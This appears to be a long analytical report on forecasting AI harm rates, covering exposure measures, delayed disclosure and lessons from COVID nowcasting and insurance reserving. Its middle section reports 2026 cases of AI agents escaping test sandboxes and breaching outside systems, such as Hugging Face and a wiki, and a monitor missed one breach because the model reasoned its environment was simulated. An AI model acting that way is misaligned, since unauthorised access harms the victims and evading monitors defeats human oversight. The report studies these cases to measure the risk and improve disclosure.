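Dividing incidents by the number of users can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that registered users triple from 100 million to 300 million, but many of the new users hardly use the chatbot, so risky conversations rise only from 10 million to 15 million. If one in 100,000 risky conversations causes harm both before and after the increase, incidents rise from 100 to 150. Incidents per million users still fall from 1 to 0.5, even though a risky conversation is as likely to cause harm as before.

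The same formula describes this error and the one from old figures:

*apparent safety multiplier = true multiplier × growth in risky use ÷ growth in the figure used*

Here it gives 1 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. In the earlier example, it gives 0.58 × 1.73 ÷ 1 = 1, where the divisor is 1 because the old exposure figure had not grown.

Adoption surveys can misstate exposure because they count light users in full. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Adoption will grow faster than use if the next firms to adopt AI use it even less, and more slowly than use if existing users hand over more of their work.

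### Treating exposure as an estimate

Forecasters can nowcast exposure in much the same way as incidents. They start with the last published figure and project it forward to the present:

*exposure now = last figure × (yearly growth factor)^(age in months ÷ 12)*

The growth factor is uncertain, so the result needs an interval. In the chatbot example, suppose that growth is probably threefold a year but could be anywhere from 2-fold to 4.5-fold. Present exposure is then 17.3 million conversations, with a range of 14.1 to 21.2 million. Treating that range as a 95% interval and adding the chance variation in two counts of 200 incidents gives:

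| Treatment of exposure | Safety multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month-old figure, treated as current | 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Projected figure, treated as exact | 0.58 | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| Projected figure with its uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.77 |

The first interval is narrow but excludes the true value of 0.58. More incidents would make it narrower without bringing it closer to that value. The last interval is wider but still shows a clear improvement.

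This calculation assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of exposure. Often that choice matters more than the error in any one figure. The AI Index's first counts of incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Here is what happens when that growth is divided by three measures of AI use, each over a year ending in autumn 2025:

| Measure of use | Growth in use | Apparent change in harm rate |
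|---|---|---|
| US workers using generative AI at work | 31% | 18% rise |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 68% | 8% fall |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 220% | 52% fall |

The first two growth rates come from Allen, and the third from the increase from 250 million to 800 million users in IT之家's table. None of these measures fits the whole database, which also includes driverless cars and deepfakes. Reporting all three rows shows that the data do not support a claim that AI has become twice as safe, which the last row alone would suggest. A narrower question, such as how much harm occurs per agent run, would reduce the disagreement more than further work on a general rate.

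Differences in level are less of a problem, because two measures give the same trend in the harm rate if the ratio between them stays constant. In the same survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure has probably grown faster, though, because large firms have been adopting AI faster, according to Willison's chart of the Census data.

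### When a safety measure changes exposure

Some safety measures work by reducing use, such as restricting a capability to approved customers or postponing a release. Dividing incidents by exposure hides this benefit, as it does for Cruise's suspension of its driverless cars. If a restriction halves both agent runs and incidents, the harm rate stays the same but total harm falls by half. Forecasters should therefore estimate a measure's effects on exposure and on the harm rate separately, then multiply them.

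A forecast should count exposure to a product from the date it becomes available in each region. OpenAI introduced dots in September 2026, but Mediasat reports that users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland got access only in December. A forecast for those countries should therefore start counting exposure to dots in December and take the harm rate from places that already had them. Any incidents that follow will reflect the launch rather than an increase in how dangerous dots are.

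Users may also move to another system. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% during 2024 and 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. But its weekly users rose from 140 million to about 850 million over the same period, so the lower share mainly reflects faster growth elsewhere and is not evidence that safeguards drove people away. Total chatbot use grew by a factor a third larger than ChatGPT's user count did, so dividing incidents from all chatbots by ChatGPT's users would overstate the latest harm rate by a third relative to the first.

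To see what displacement could do, suppose that a chatbot has 10 million risky conversations a year, of which 10% are harmful. It introduces a restriction that halves the number of conversations. Another chatbot gives harmful answers in 20% of such conversations:

| Share of lost conversations that move to the other chatbot | Harmful conversations on the first | Added on the other | Total | Overall change |
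|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million | 0 | 0.5 million | Halved |
| Half | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 1 million | None |
| All | 0.5 million | 1 million | 1.5 million | 50% rise |

The first company's own data would show that harm had halved in every case. To tell the cases apart, a forecaster would need usage figures from both companies, or a survey asking people who stopped using the first chatbot what they use now. Until such data exist, a forecast of total harm should cover a range of assumptions about how many people switch and how safe the alternative is.

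## The 2026 AI agent breaches and their late disclosure

Agents are the fastest-growing part of AI use. In 2026, during tests and training, agents run by several developers accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. Some of these breaches became public within a week, but others took several months. In the meantime, the developers paused some of their work and added new controls, yet the number of disclosures rose.

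### Dates of the known cases

| Case | Happened | Found by the developer | Victim or government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September | About 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | – | – | About 19 September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | By 24 September |
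| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed first | 16 July |
| Meta | By 5 August | – | – | 5 August |
| OpenAI, German wiki | By August | Weeks before disclosure | European Commission told, date withheld | 4 September |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | – | By 25 September |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI's website | 20 October | – | Epoch AI noticed itself | 16 November |

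A dash marks a missing date. The best-documented rows are based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic described its fourth case in a later assessment. The dates for Google, Meta and the Australian portal are less certain.

In the wiki case, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German site for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

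The agents in the last row belonged to an outside research company rather than to the model's developer. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, from a Russian technology site, reports that about 40 agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI, which later logged 36,411 requests in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

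The date of discovery depends on what counts as discovery. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant that access was. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents on 20 July, eight weeks after the first recorded case of unintended internet access.

The table also covers only a fraction of the known events. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents, at most about a third. No court has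 tested the allegations, and the losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks.

### What a forecaster knew each month

Eight of the cases were public by the end of September. The version of the reporting triangle below sorts them by the month they happened. Each column is a data vintage. Anthropic's first three cases count as one set of events, dated to April.

| Month of the breach | Public by end of June | End of July | End of August | End of September |
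|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| May | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| June | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| July | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| September | – | – | – | 1 |
| No firm date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Public so far** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **8** |
| **Had already happened** | **at least 4** | **at least 5** | **at least 7** | **at least 8** |

A forecaster relying on public cases at the end of June would have counted no breaches, although at least four sets had already happened. At the end of August, the public record still listed no breaches for January, May or June. Even the last column is incomplete, because California's figures imply that many OpenAI incidents remain unpublished.

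The OECD's incident monitor can make old harms look new. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but describes breaches between April and July. Anyone counting entries by date would place these breaches after Anthropic had introduced its new controls.

### The pauses and new controls

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds an internal service that its agents had overloaded, removes exposed credentials and resumes cybersecurity tests |
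| From 19 July | OpenAI stops the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, then quarantines the main model involved and delays some training |
| 23 July | Anthropic stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training for several weeks, and OpenAI commits to a two-week training pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that its tests and most of the paused training have resumed under new monitoring |
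| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |

Anthropic describes its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) discusses them alongside OpenAI's August pause. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI said in September it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

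OpenAI's first response did not keep its agents off the internet. They regained access on 8 July, the day the company finished rebuilding the service, and broke into Hugging Face three days later. A forecaster who lowered their risk estimate on 8 July because OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem would have been wrong within the week.

Like Cruise's suspension, the later pauses reduce exposure without lowering the risk per run. If a developer makes up the lost runs afterward, the pause has only postponed the breaches it seemed to prevent.

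A partial restart can also lower the breach rate without making the remaining work safer, just as removing Cruise's miles lowers the robotaxi industry's crash rate. Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments closed after most others had reopened. The rate will rise again when the closed environments reopen, unless the new controls work there.

The new controls are a better reason to lower the estimated rate. Anthropic built software that detects an agent trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before July, Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on samples of test records after the fact. A forecaster should date the possible change in Anthropic's breach rate from the restart under the new monitoring, not from the start of the pause.

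### Why disclosures rose after the controls

Two of the eight sets of breaches became public in July, one in August and five in September. Only one of the five cases disclosed in September had happened that month, so the monthly counts are a poor measure of whether controls were working at the time.

The others surfaced largely because people had begun looking for them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later, and within a day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

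While preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found that its first search had missed some tests with internet access. The missed tests included the January breach. This led the company to search about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

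The wider search found the same four cases again, which is some evidence that few similar ones remain. If the search had only a 50% chance of detecting each breach, it would find all four one time in 16. However, Anthropic already knew about these cases when it designed the search, so they are an easier test than an unknown breach would be.

Retrospective audits can keep adding old cases for a long time. Mills reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. Many were not yet public. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so a forecaster should not add them all to the breaches in the table. But if even 1 in 1,000 were a comparable breach, the reviews would add dozens of cases.

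The Hugging Face scandal made people look harder for cases, as media coverage does with side effects, but an audit can also find cases from before the scandal. If the forecaster sorts cases by when they happened, the audit raises the counts for earlier months and can make a later improvement easier to see.

### Why the average delay is too short

A forecaster correcting for late disclosure with the average delay so far would have used about 56 days at the end of July and about 96 days at the end of September. At the end of July, only two datable cases were public. Hugging Face had a delay of 5 days, and Anthropic's first three incidents had a delay of about 106 days if the earliest happened in mid-April. By the end of September, six datable cases were public.

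The early average was too short because cases with long delays had not yet become public. Suppose that two breaches happen every month, and one becomes public after one month and the other after seven. The true average delay is four months. After six months, a forecaster has seen only cases with a one-month delay. After a year, 11 of the faster cases and 5 of the slower ones are public, and their average delay is 2.9 months, still short of the true average.

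The same bias makes detection appear to improve. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January breach and about three to find the earliest of the April cases. OpenAI took nine days to find the Hugging Face breach after it began, and minutes in September. Better monitoring may explain much of this, but the data cannot yet include a September breach that takes seven months to find, so the trend would look similar even if detection had not improved.

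Statisticians can correct for this by comparing each delay with the longest delay that could have been observed:

*chance of seeing a delay of d days = chance of a delay of d days ÷ chance of disclosure within the time available*

The Medicare portal case took 98 days to become public, out of a possible 104 by the end of September. The delays in the January and May cases were also more than 90% of the longest possible by that date. Under the simplest model, an exponential distribution, the six delays are so long relative to the time available that the best-fitting average is infinite, so the data don't put an upper limit on the average delay.

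The model assumes that the chance of disclosure depends on a breach's age, but several old cases surfaced in the same month, probably because of the summer's investigations. This result therefore does not mean that most breaches stay secret forever. Knowing which records each company has searched, and for which months, would help a forecaster more than fitting a more elaborate curve to six delays.

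### What would show that the controls worked

A useful comparison would count breaches by the date they happened, divide them by the number of agent runs, and search both periods equally hard:

*breach rate = breaches in the period found by a fixed search ÷ agent runs in the period*

Suppose 20 breaches happened in a million runs before the controls and 10 in a million runs afterwards. If the company found a quarter of the earlier breaches and all of the later ones, it would count 5 and then 10, and the controls would appear to have doubled the risk. Searching the earlier records again with the newer method would show that the risk had halved. Anthropic's search of 481 million records helps with this, but a forecaster would also need the number of comparable runs in each month.

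A fixed search can still miss certain breaches. Anthropic tested a newer monitor on the three incidents from July's disclosure, and it missed the one involving Mythos 5, which the company considers the most concerning. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If newer models produced more of this kind of reasoning, the number of breaches detected could fall even if the actual number did not.

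Developers should report blocked attempts as well as breaches. If attempts stay level while breaches fall, the barriers have improved but the models' behaviour has not. A forecaster would then expect more breaches wherever someone runs the same models without those barriers.

Forecasters can also detect a change in the rate much sooner by counting attempts. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. A forecaster needs about 20 expected incidents to recognise a halving, which would take about 940,000 runs at that rate. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. At that rate, 244 runs would be enough.

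The two rates measure different things. The Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and an unauthorised action may be less serious than the breaches Anthropic counted. A fall in unauthorised actions is therefore a leading indicator, and a forecaster has to judge how closely breaches will follow it.

Anthropic has published one comparison of this kind. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This implies a safety multiplier of about 0.38 for the change of model. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

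Outside investigators could make such measurements more credible. METR has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access to records, including those from outside the months of the breaches. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is piloting a programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to models, training data and monitoring systems, although OpenAI can withhold some material. If these investigators published the number of runs searched alongside the number of breaches found, forecasters could calculate a rate.

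### How little eight cases can show

Of the six sets of breaches that can be dated, five happened from January to July and one in August or September. The rate was therefore 0.71 a month before most of the new controls and 0.5 a month afterwards, which gives a safety multiplier of 0.7. The 95% interval runs from about 0.015 to 6, so the controls might have prevented nearly all breaches, or breaches might have become six times as frequent. The calculation also assumes constant exposure and equally complete data for both periods, and neither is likely.

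If Anthropic examined another 141,006 comparable runs and found no breaches, there would still be some doubt about whether the risk had fallen. The first set of runs had three incidents, and if the risk had not changed, three incidents spread across two sets of equal size would all fall in the first set one time in eight.

The cases are not independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside vendor. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the OpenAI and Meta cases reportedly involved that vendor too. Correcting the vendor's test environments could therefore prevent several breaches at once, but forecasters would learn little from this about agents in other settings.

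After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make it much harder to dismiss the problem as one company's mistake. They are still little help in estimating how often breaches happen, because nobody has published the total number of agent runs across the industry.

### What the reporting laws require

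Mandatory reports could shorten these delays, but the current laws cover only some of the breaches:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
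| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for the most severe, 15 days for others | EU AI Office |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Californian and Article 73 deadlines and explains that New York adopted California's definition of an incident. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the 72-hour limit when she signed the law in December 2025. The Article 55 deadlines come from Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that such deadlines are in the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed, and notes that the wiki case does not fit neatly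 into the code's categories.

California's narrow definition covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that, outside tests designed to elicit deception, deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

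A short deadline would not have made the older breaches visible much sooner, because SB 53 counts the deadline from when the developer discovers an incident, not from when it happens. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's April case, which the company discovered on 24 July, a report filed within 15 days could have arrived as late as 8 August, more than three months after the event and nine days after Anthropic disclosed it publicly.

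Forecasters also do not automatically see reports made to a government, because none of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when, according to Fortune. SB 53 provides for an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information from January 2027. No count of reports under any of these laws appears to have been published so far. The figures of 27 and more than 80 come from California's lawsuit instead.

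Other industries show that much fuller reporting is possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US authorities receive reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. The reports come through at least 11 systems, so the authorities don't depend on one company or profession. A comparable system for AI would also collect reports from victims, testing vendors and cloud providers, some of which may notice a breach before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

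Wei and Heim also warn that the threat of penalties can discourage voluntary reports. California is seeking penalties for each violation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which could make other companies more reluctant to publish what they find. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI promises disclosure "even when significance is uncertain" in its September framework, which should raise future counts. Either effect could change the number of disclosures in 2027 even if the number of breaches stays the same.

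## What epidemic forecasting and insurance do when delayed data change

New laws, audits and publicity can change how quickly AI incidents become known, but a handful of breaches is too few to measure by how much. Epidemiologists and insurers also face changing delays, but they have thousands of dated records, so they can check whether a forecast failed because the harm changed, the delays changed, or both.

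### From a lockdown to the death count

A lockdown can reduce infections within days, but people infected just before it will still fall ill, get tested and, in some cases, die afterwards. Symptoms begin about five days after infection on average. *Improving the Estimation of the COVID-19 Effective Reproduction Number using Nowcasting* (Salas, 2020) notes that a test result could then take a week or longer in Mexico, and that the health ministry sometimes updated records of events 90 days old. Deaths happen later and have their own reporting delay. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) found that it took ten weeks for 90% of COVID-19 deaths to reach Brazil's national hospital database.

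Epidemiologists link deaths to infections by weighting past infections by the delay. In the version in *Modelling the Evolution of COVID-19 in High-Incidence European Countries and Regions*, each earlier day *s* contributes to the deaths on day *t*:

*expected deaths on day t = sum over all earlier days s of (infections on day s × fatality ratio × share of fatal cases that end t − s days after infection)*

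The fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. To predict recorded deaths, a forecaster adds the reporting delay to the time between infection and death.

Suppose that 1% of infected people die. Of these deaths, 20% enter the records two weeks after infection, 30% after three weeks, 30% after four and 20% after five. Infections double every week until a lockdown begins in week 1, then halve every week:

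| Week | New infections | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 113 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 225 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 450 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 600 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 600 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 450 |
| 6 | 1,563 | 225 |

The lockdown worked at once, but weekly deaths rose more than fivefold before they fell. A forecaster who extended the doubling from week 2 would have predicted 1,800 deaths for week 4, three times the actual number. Someone who knew the infections up to week 2 could have correctly predicted weeks 3 and 4, because everyone whose death appears in those weeks had been infected by then.

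Late reports can create the opposite error, making a growing epidemic look as if it is shrinking. Hawryluk and colleagues estimated Brazil's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The estimate based on deaths on file on 23 November 2020 was below 1, but the more complete file of 8 February 2021 showed that the epidemic had been growing in November.

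### The dispute over what lockdowns achieved

Researchers can also use the delay equation in reverse to estimate infections from deaths. A team at Imperial College London did this for 11 European countries in 2020. According to *The coronavirus response*, an article on the influence of such models, the team estimated that interventions had prevented 3.1 million deaths and that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%. The team could not separate the effects of the other interventions because the countries had introduced their measures so close together in time.

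Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that the reproduction number falls even without interventions, because fewer people are left to infect. That effect is small early in an epidemic. If 5% of the population has been infected and is immune, the number falls by only about 5%. They also mentioned voluntary changes in behaviour, which are harder to dismiss. People may become more careful when deaths make the news, which is also when governments tend to act.

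*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) reconstructs infections from British deaths using as few assumptions as possible. Its results suggest that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown of 24 March 2020.

Any such result depends heavily on the assumed delay. In the example above, recorded deaths peak between weeks 3 and 4, and the average delay is three and a half weeks, so infections peaked in week 0. A researcher who assumed an average of four and a half weeks would place the peak a week earlier and conclude that the lockdown came too late to cause the decline.

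Even if infections were already falling, a lockdown may have made them fall faster. Sweden had no lockdown in the spring of 2020, so its death figures can be used to estimate the effect of one. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* compares the country with a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted mix of countries that did lock down. It estimates that a lockdown would have reduced Sweden's COVID-19 deaths by 40% by 17 May, close to another study's estimate of 34%. The two estimates for mid-June differ more, at 41% and 25%, partly because the studies measured deaths differently.

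The Swedish and Imperial results are compatible because they use different baselines. Imperial's figure of 3.1 million deaths is relative to a Europe with no interventions, while the Swedish estimate is relative to a country with milder measures and cautious citizens. Forecasters who estimate a safety multiplier for an AI safeguard likewise have to state whether they are comparing it with no safeguards or with what the developer and its users would have done anyway.

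### How forecasts did at turning points

From 2020 to 2024, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of research teams and combined them into an "ensemble" forecast. Because the teams submitted them in advance, researchers could later check how often the outcome fell inside the stated interval. This share is called coverage, and for a 95% interval it should be about 95%.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. The share of reported counts that fell within the 95% prediction intervals dropped below 50% as cases surged in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. They predicted increases most often for the weeks when cases peaked.

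At state level, only 7 of 22 models beat a baseline that repeated the latest count with a wide interval around it. Only three of the 26 models in the whole study assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the actual count was outside the 95% interval for most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

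The Hub's leaders had already stopped publishing ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead and of hospital admissions more than 14 days ahead (Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2021). Their informal rule was that coverage should never stay below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Overall averages would have hidden the problem, because long-range forecasts could look accurate for months and then fail for several weeks.

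Forecasts of deaths were more reliable. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and that its 95% intervals covered the observed deaths 90% of the time. But it made the same mistakes at turning points, predicting too few deaths as they rose and too many as they fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, coverage fell below 80%.

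Deaths are easier to predict because cases come before them. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* tested this with two models. Two weeks ahead, a model that calculated deaths from earlier cases had 22% more error than an ensemble of many teams' forecasts, while a model that ignored cases had 79% more. The first model got worse at three and four weeks, when it relied more on predicted cases and less on known ones.

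Cases have no equally good early signal. Reich and colleagues found that data from digital sources improved case forecasts modestly, mostly while cases were stable, and that the improvement often disappeared when cases rose quickly. A leading indicator of AI harm could fail in the same way, so forecasters should test it on periods when the harm rate changed.

However, they should not test it only on those periods. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only at turning points rewards models that constantly predict dramatic changes. A model that predicts a fall every month will be right in the month a safety measure takes effect, but it will also have predicted many falls that did not happen.

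### Estimating events and delays together

A simple nowcast divides the reports received so far by a fixed share. If that share may have changed, a forecaster has to estimate it along with the number of events. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, describe a method that combines two models. The first is a Poisson model for the counts in the reporting triangle:

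*expected reports about day t that arrive d days later = expected events on day t × share of reports with a delay of d days*

The second is a hazard model for the delays. The hazard is the chance that an event nobody has reported yet is reported on the next day. The shares follow from the hazards:

*share with a delay of d days = hazard at d × chance that the event is still unreported by then*

If the hazard is 50% on the first day, 60% on the second and 100% on the third, then 50% of reports arrive on the first day, another 30% (0.6 × 50%) on the second, and the remaining 20% on the third.

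The hazards can depend on the date of the event and on the date of the report. A new form that only recent patients fill in would change the delays only for recent events. An office that closes on Sundays delays every report due that day, however old the event.

The method is Bayesian. It starts from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrows the range as data arrive. The prior here allows the number of events to change gradually. The method produces a range for each day's events that includes the uncertainty about delays. Lison and colleagues found that smoothing the counts first and analysing them afterwards caused a bias when delays were long, and that estimating everything together avoided it.

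English hospital data show why the two parts need separating. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (Stoner, Economou and Halliday, 2020) looks at deaths in the East of England on 2 and 4 May 2020. Hospitals reported about the same number of deaths within the first day for both dates, but the final total for 2 May was much higher. Anyone who assumed that first-day reports were a fixed share of the final total would have missed the difference.

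Forecasters often take the shortcut of assuming fixed delays but estimating them only from recent weeks. Stoner and colleagues caution that this blurs sudden changes if it uses too many weeks. Hawryluk and colleagues developed a more flexible model for Brazil's deaths, which compared well with both this shortcut and the estimates of a small panel of epidemiologists.

### The chain ladder and a reform that speeds up claims

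Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet. Their standard method, the chain ladder, scales up recent claim totals by how much earlier totals grew as late reports came in.

Suppose that 100 claims arise every month. Fifty arrive in the same month, 30 in the next and 20 in the month after that, so the running total goes from 50 to 80 to 100. The insurer calculates a growth factor for each step:

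*growth factor = total claims by the later age ÷ total claims by the earlier age*

To calculate each factor, the insurer adds up the counts at two ages for all months that have reached both, then divides the later total by the earlier one. Here the factors are 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 and 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. Their product is 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, so the insurer doubles each first-month count.

The chain ladder needs no assumption about how claims vary by chance. But Bastos and colleagues explain that it corresponds to a regression in which each cell of the triangle depends on one effect for the month and one for the delay. The regression assumes that the delay effect is the same for every month, and a reform can make this assumption false.

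In April, a reform halves the harm from 100 claims to 50. It also introduces an online form, so 80% of claims arrive in the first month and the rest in the second. Forty April claims arrive in April. The insurer doubles them and projects 80, so a reduction of 50% looks like one of 20%. The estimate for April improves only as the month gets older:

| Date of estimate | April claims so far | Old growth factor | Projected total | Apparent reduction |
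|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | 40 | 2 | 80 | 20% |
| End of May | 50 | 1.25 | 62.5 | 37.5% |
| End of June | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50% |

If the reform had introduced the form without reducing harm, 80 of 100 claims would have arrived in April and the insurer would have projected 160. The reform would have seemed to raise harm by 60% even though it had no effect on harm. An AI law that sets a shorter reporting deadline could create the same false increase.

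A Bayesian model would not solve this problem in April. Forty claims could mean 80 in total with half reported, or 50 in total with 80% reported. If the prior favours gradual change, the model will assign a higher probability to the first explanation, because the second requires two large changes at once. To estimate April's total correctly, the insurer has to include the online form in the model.

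### Rewriting old records to match current practice

In 1977, the actuaries James Berquist and Richard Sherman published adjustments for insurers whose claims handling had changed. They proposed first restating the older rows of the triangle as if the insurer had always followed its current practice, and then using the chain ladder.

One adjustment corrects for changes in how fast an insurer settles claims. If an insurer used to close 50% of claims in the first year and now closes 80%, its early payments rise even if the final cost stays the same. The adjustment interpolates between the recorded numbers of closed claims and the amounts paid to estimate what the insurer would have paid in each earlier year if it had already closed 80% by then.

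The other adjustment deals with case reserves, the amounts that claims handlers set aside for open claims. If handlers become more cautious, reserves rise even though the claims are no worse. The adjustment recalculates earlier average reserves by working back from the latest average at an assumed rate of inflation. If the latest average is $10,500 and inflation is 5%, the previous year's average becomes $10,000, regardless of what handlers set aside that year.

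The same method works for the number of claims in the example. The insurer changes the old first-month counts from 50 to 80, because 80 of the 100 claims would have arrived in the first month with the online form. The growth factor becomes 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25, and multiplying April's 40 claims by 1.25 gives the correct total of 50. But the insurer must get the 80% figure from somewhere other than April's count, such as a trial of the form or a sample of claims with known accident dates.

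Overton and colleagues did something similar during England's mpox outbreak. From 30 June 2022, laboratories took an extra day to process tests, so the researchers added a day to the delays in all earlier records. When laboratories stopped processing tests on Sundays, the researchers added another day to the delays for older swabs taken on Fridays and Saturdays. They knew about these changes because they worked closely with the people who handled the data.

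The rewriting raised coverage of the 95% intervals for swab dates from 91% to 94%. The results for symptom dates were mixed. A two-day correction reduced the bias, but a score that also accounts for the width of the intervals worsened from 1.28 to 1.82 (lower is better). The paper nevertheless describes the performance as consistently improved.

### Checking whether delays have changed

Often nobody tells the forecaster that reporting has changed. One check is to sort reports by the date they arrived and compare their delays. Here are the claims in the example:

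| Claims arriving in | From the same month | From one month before | From two months before | Average delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.70 |
| April | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.78 |
| May | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.71 |
| June | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |

The average delay is misleading at first. It rises in April, even though reporting has become faster, because new claims have fallen while older ones keep arriving. A better check is to compare each month's second batch of claims with its first. That ratio was 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 for March's claims and 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 for April's.

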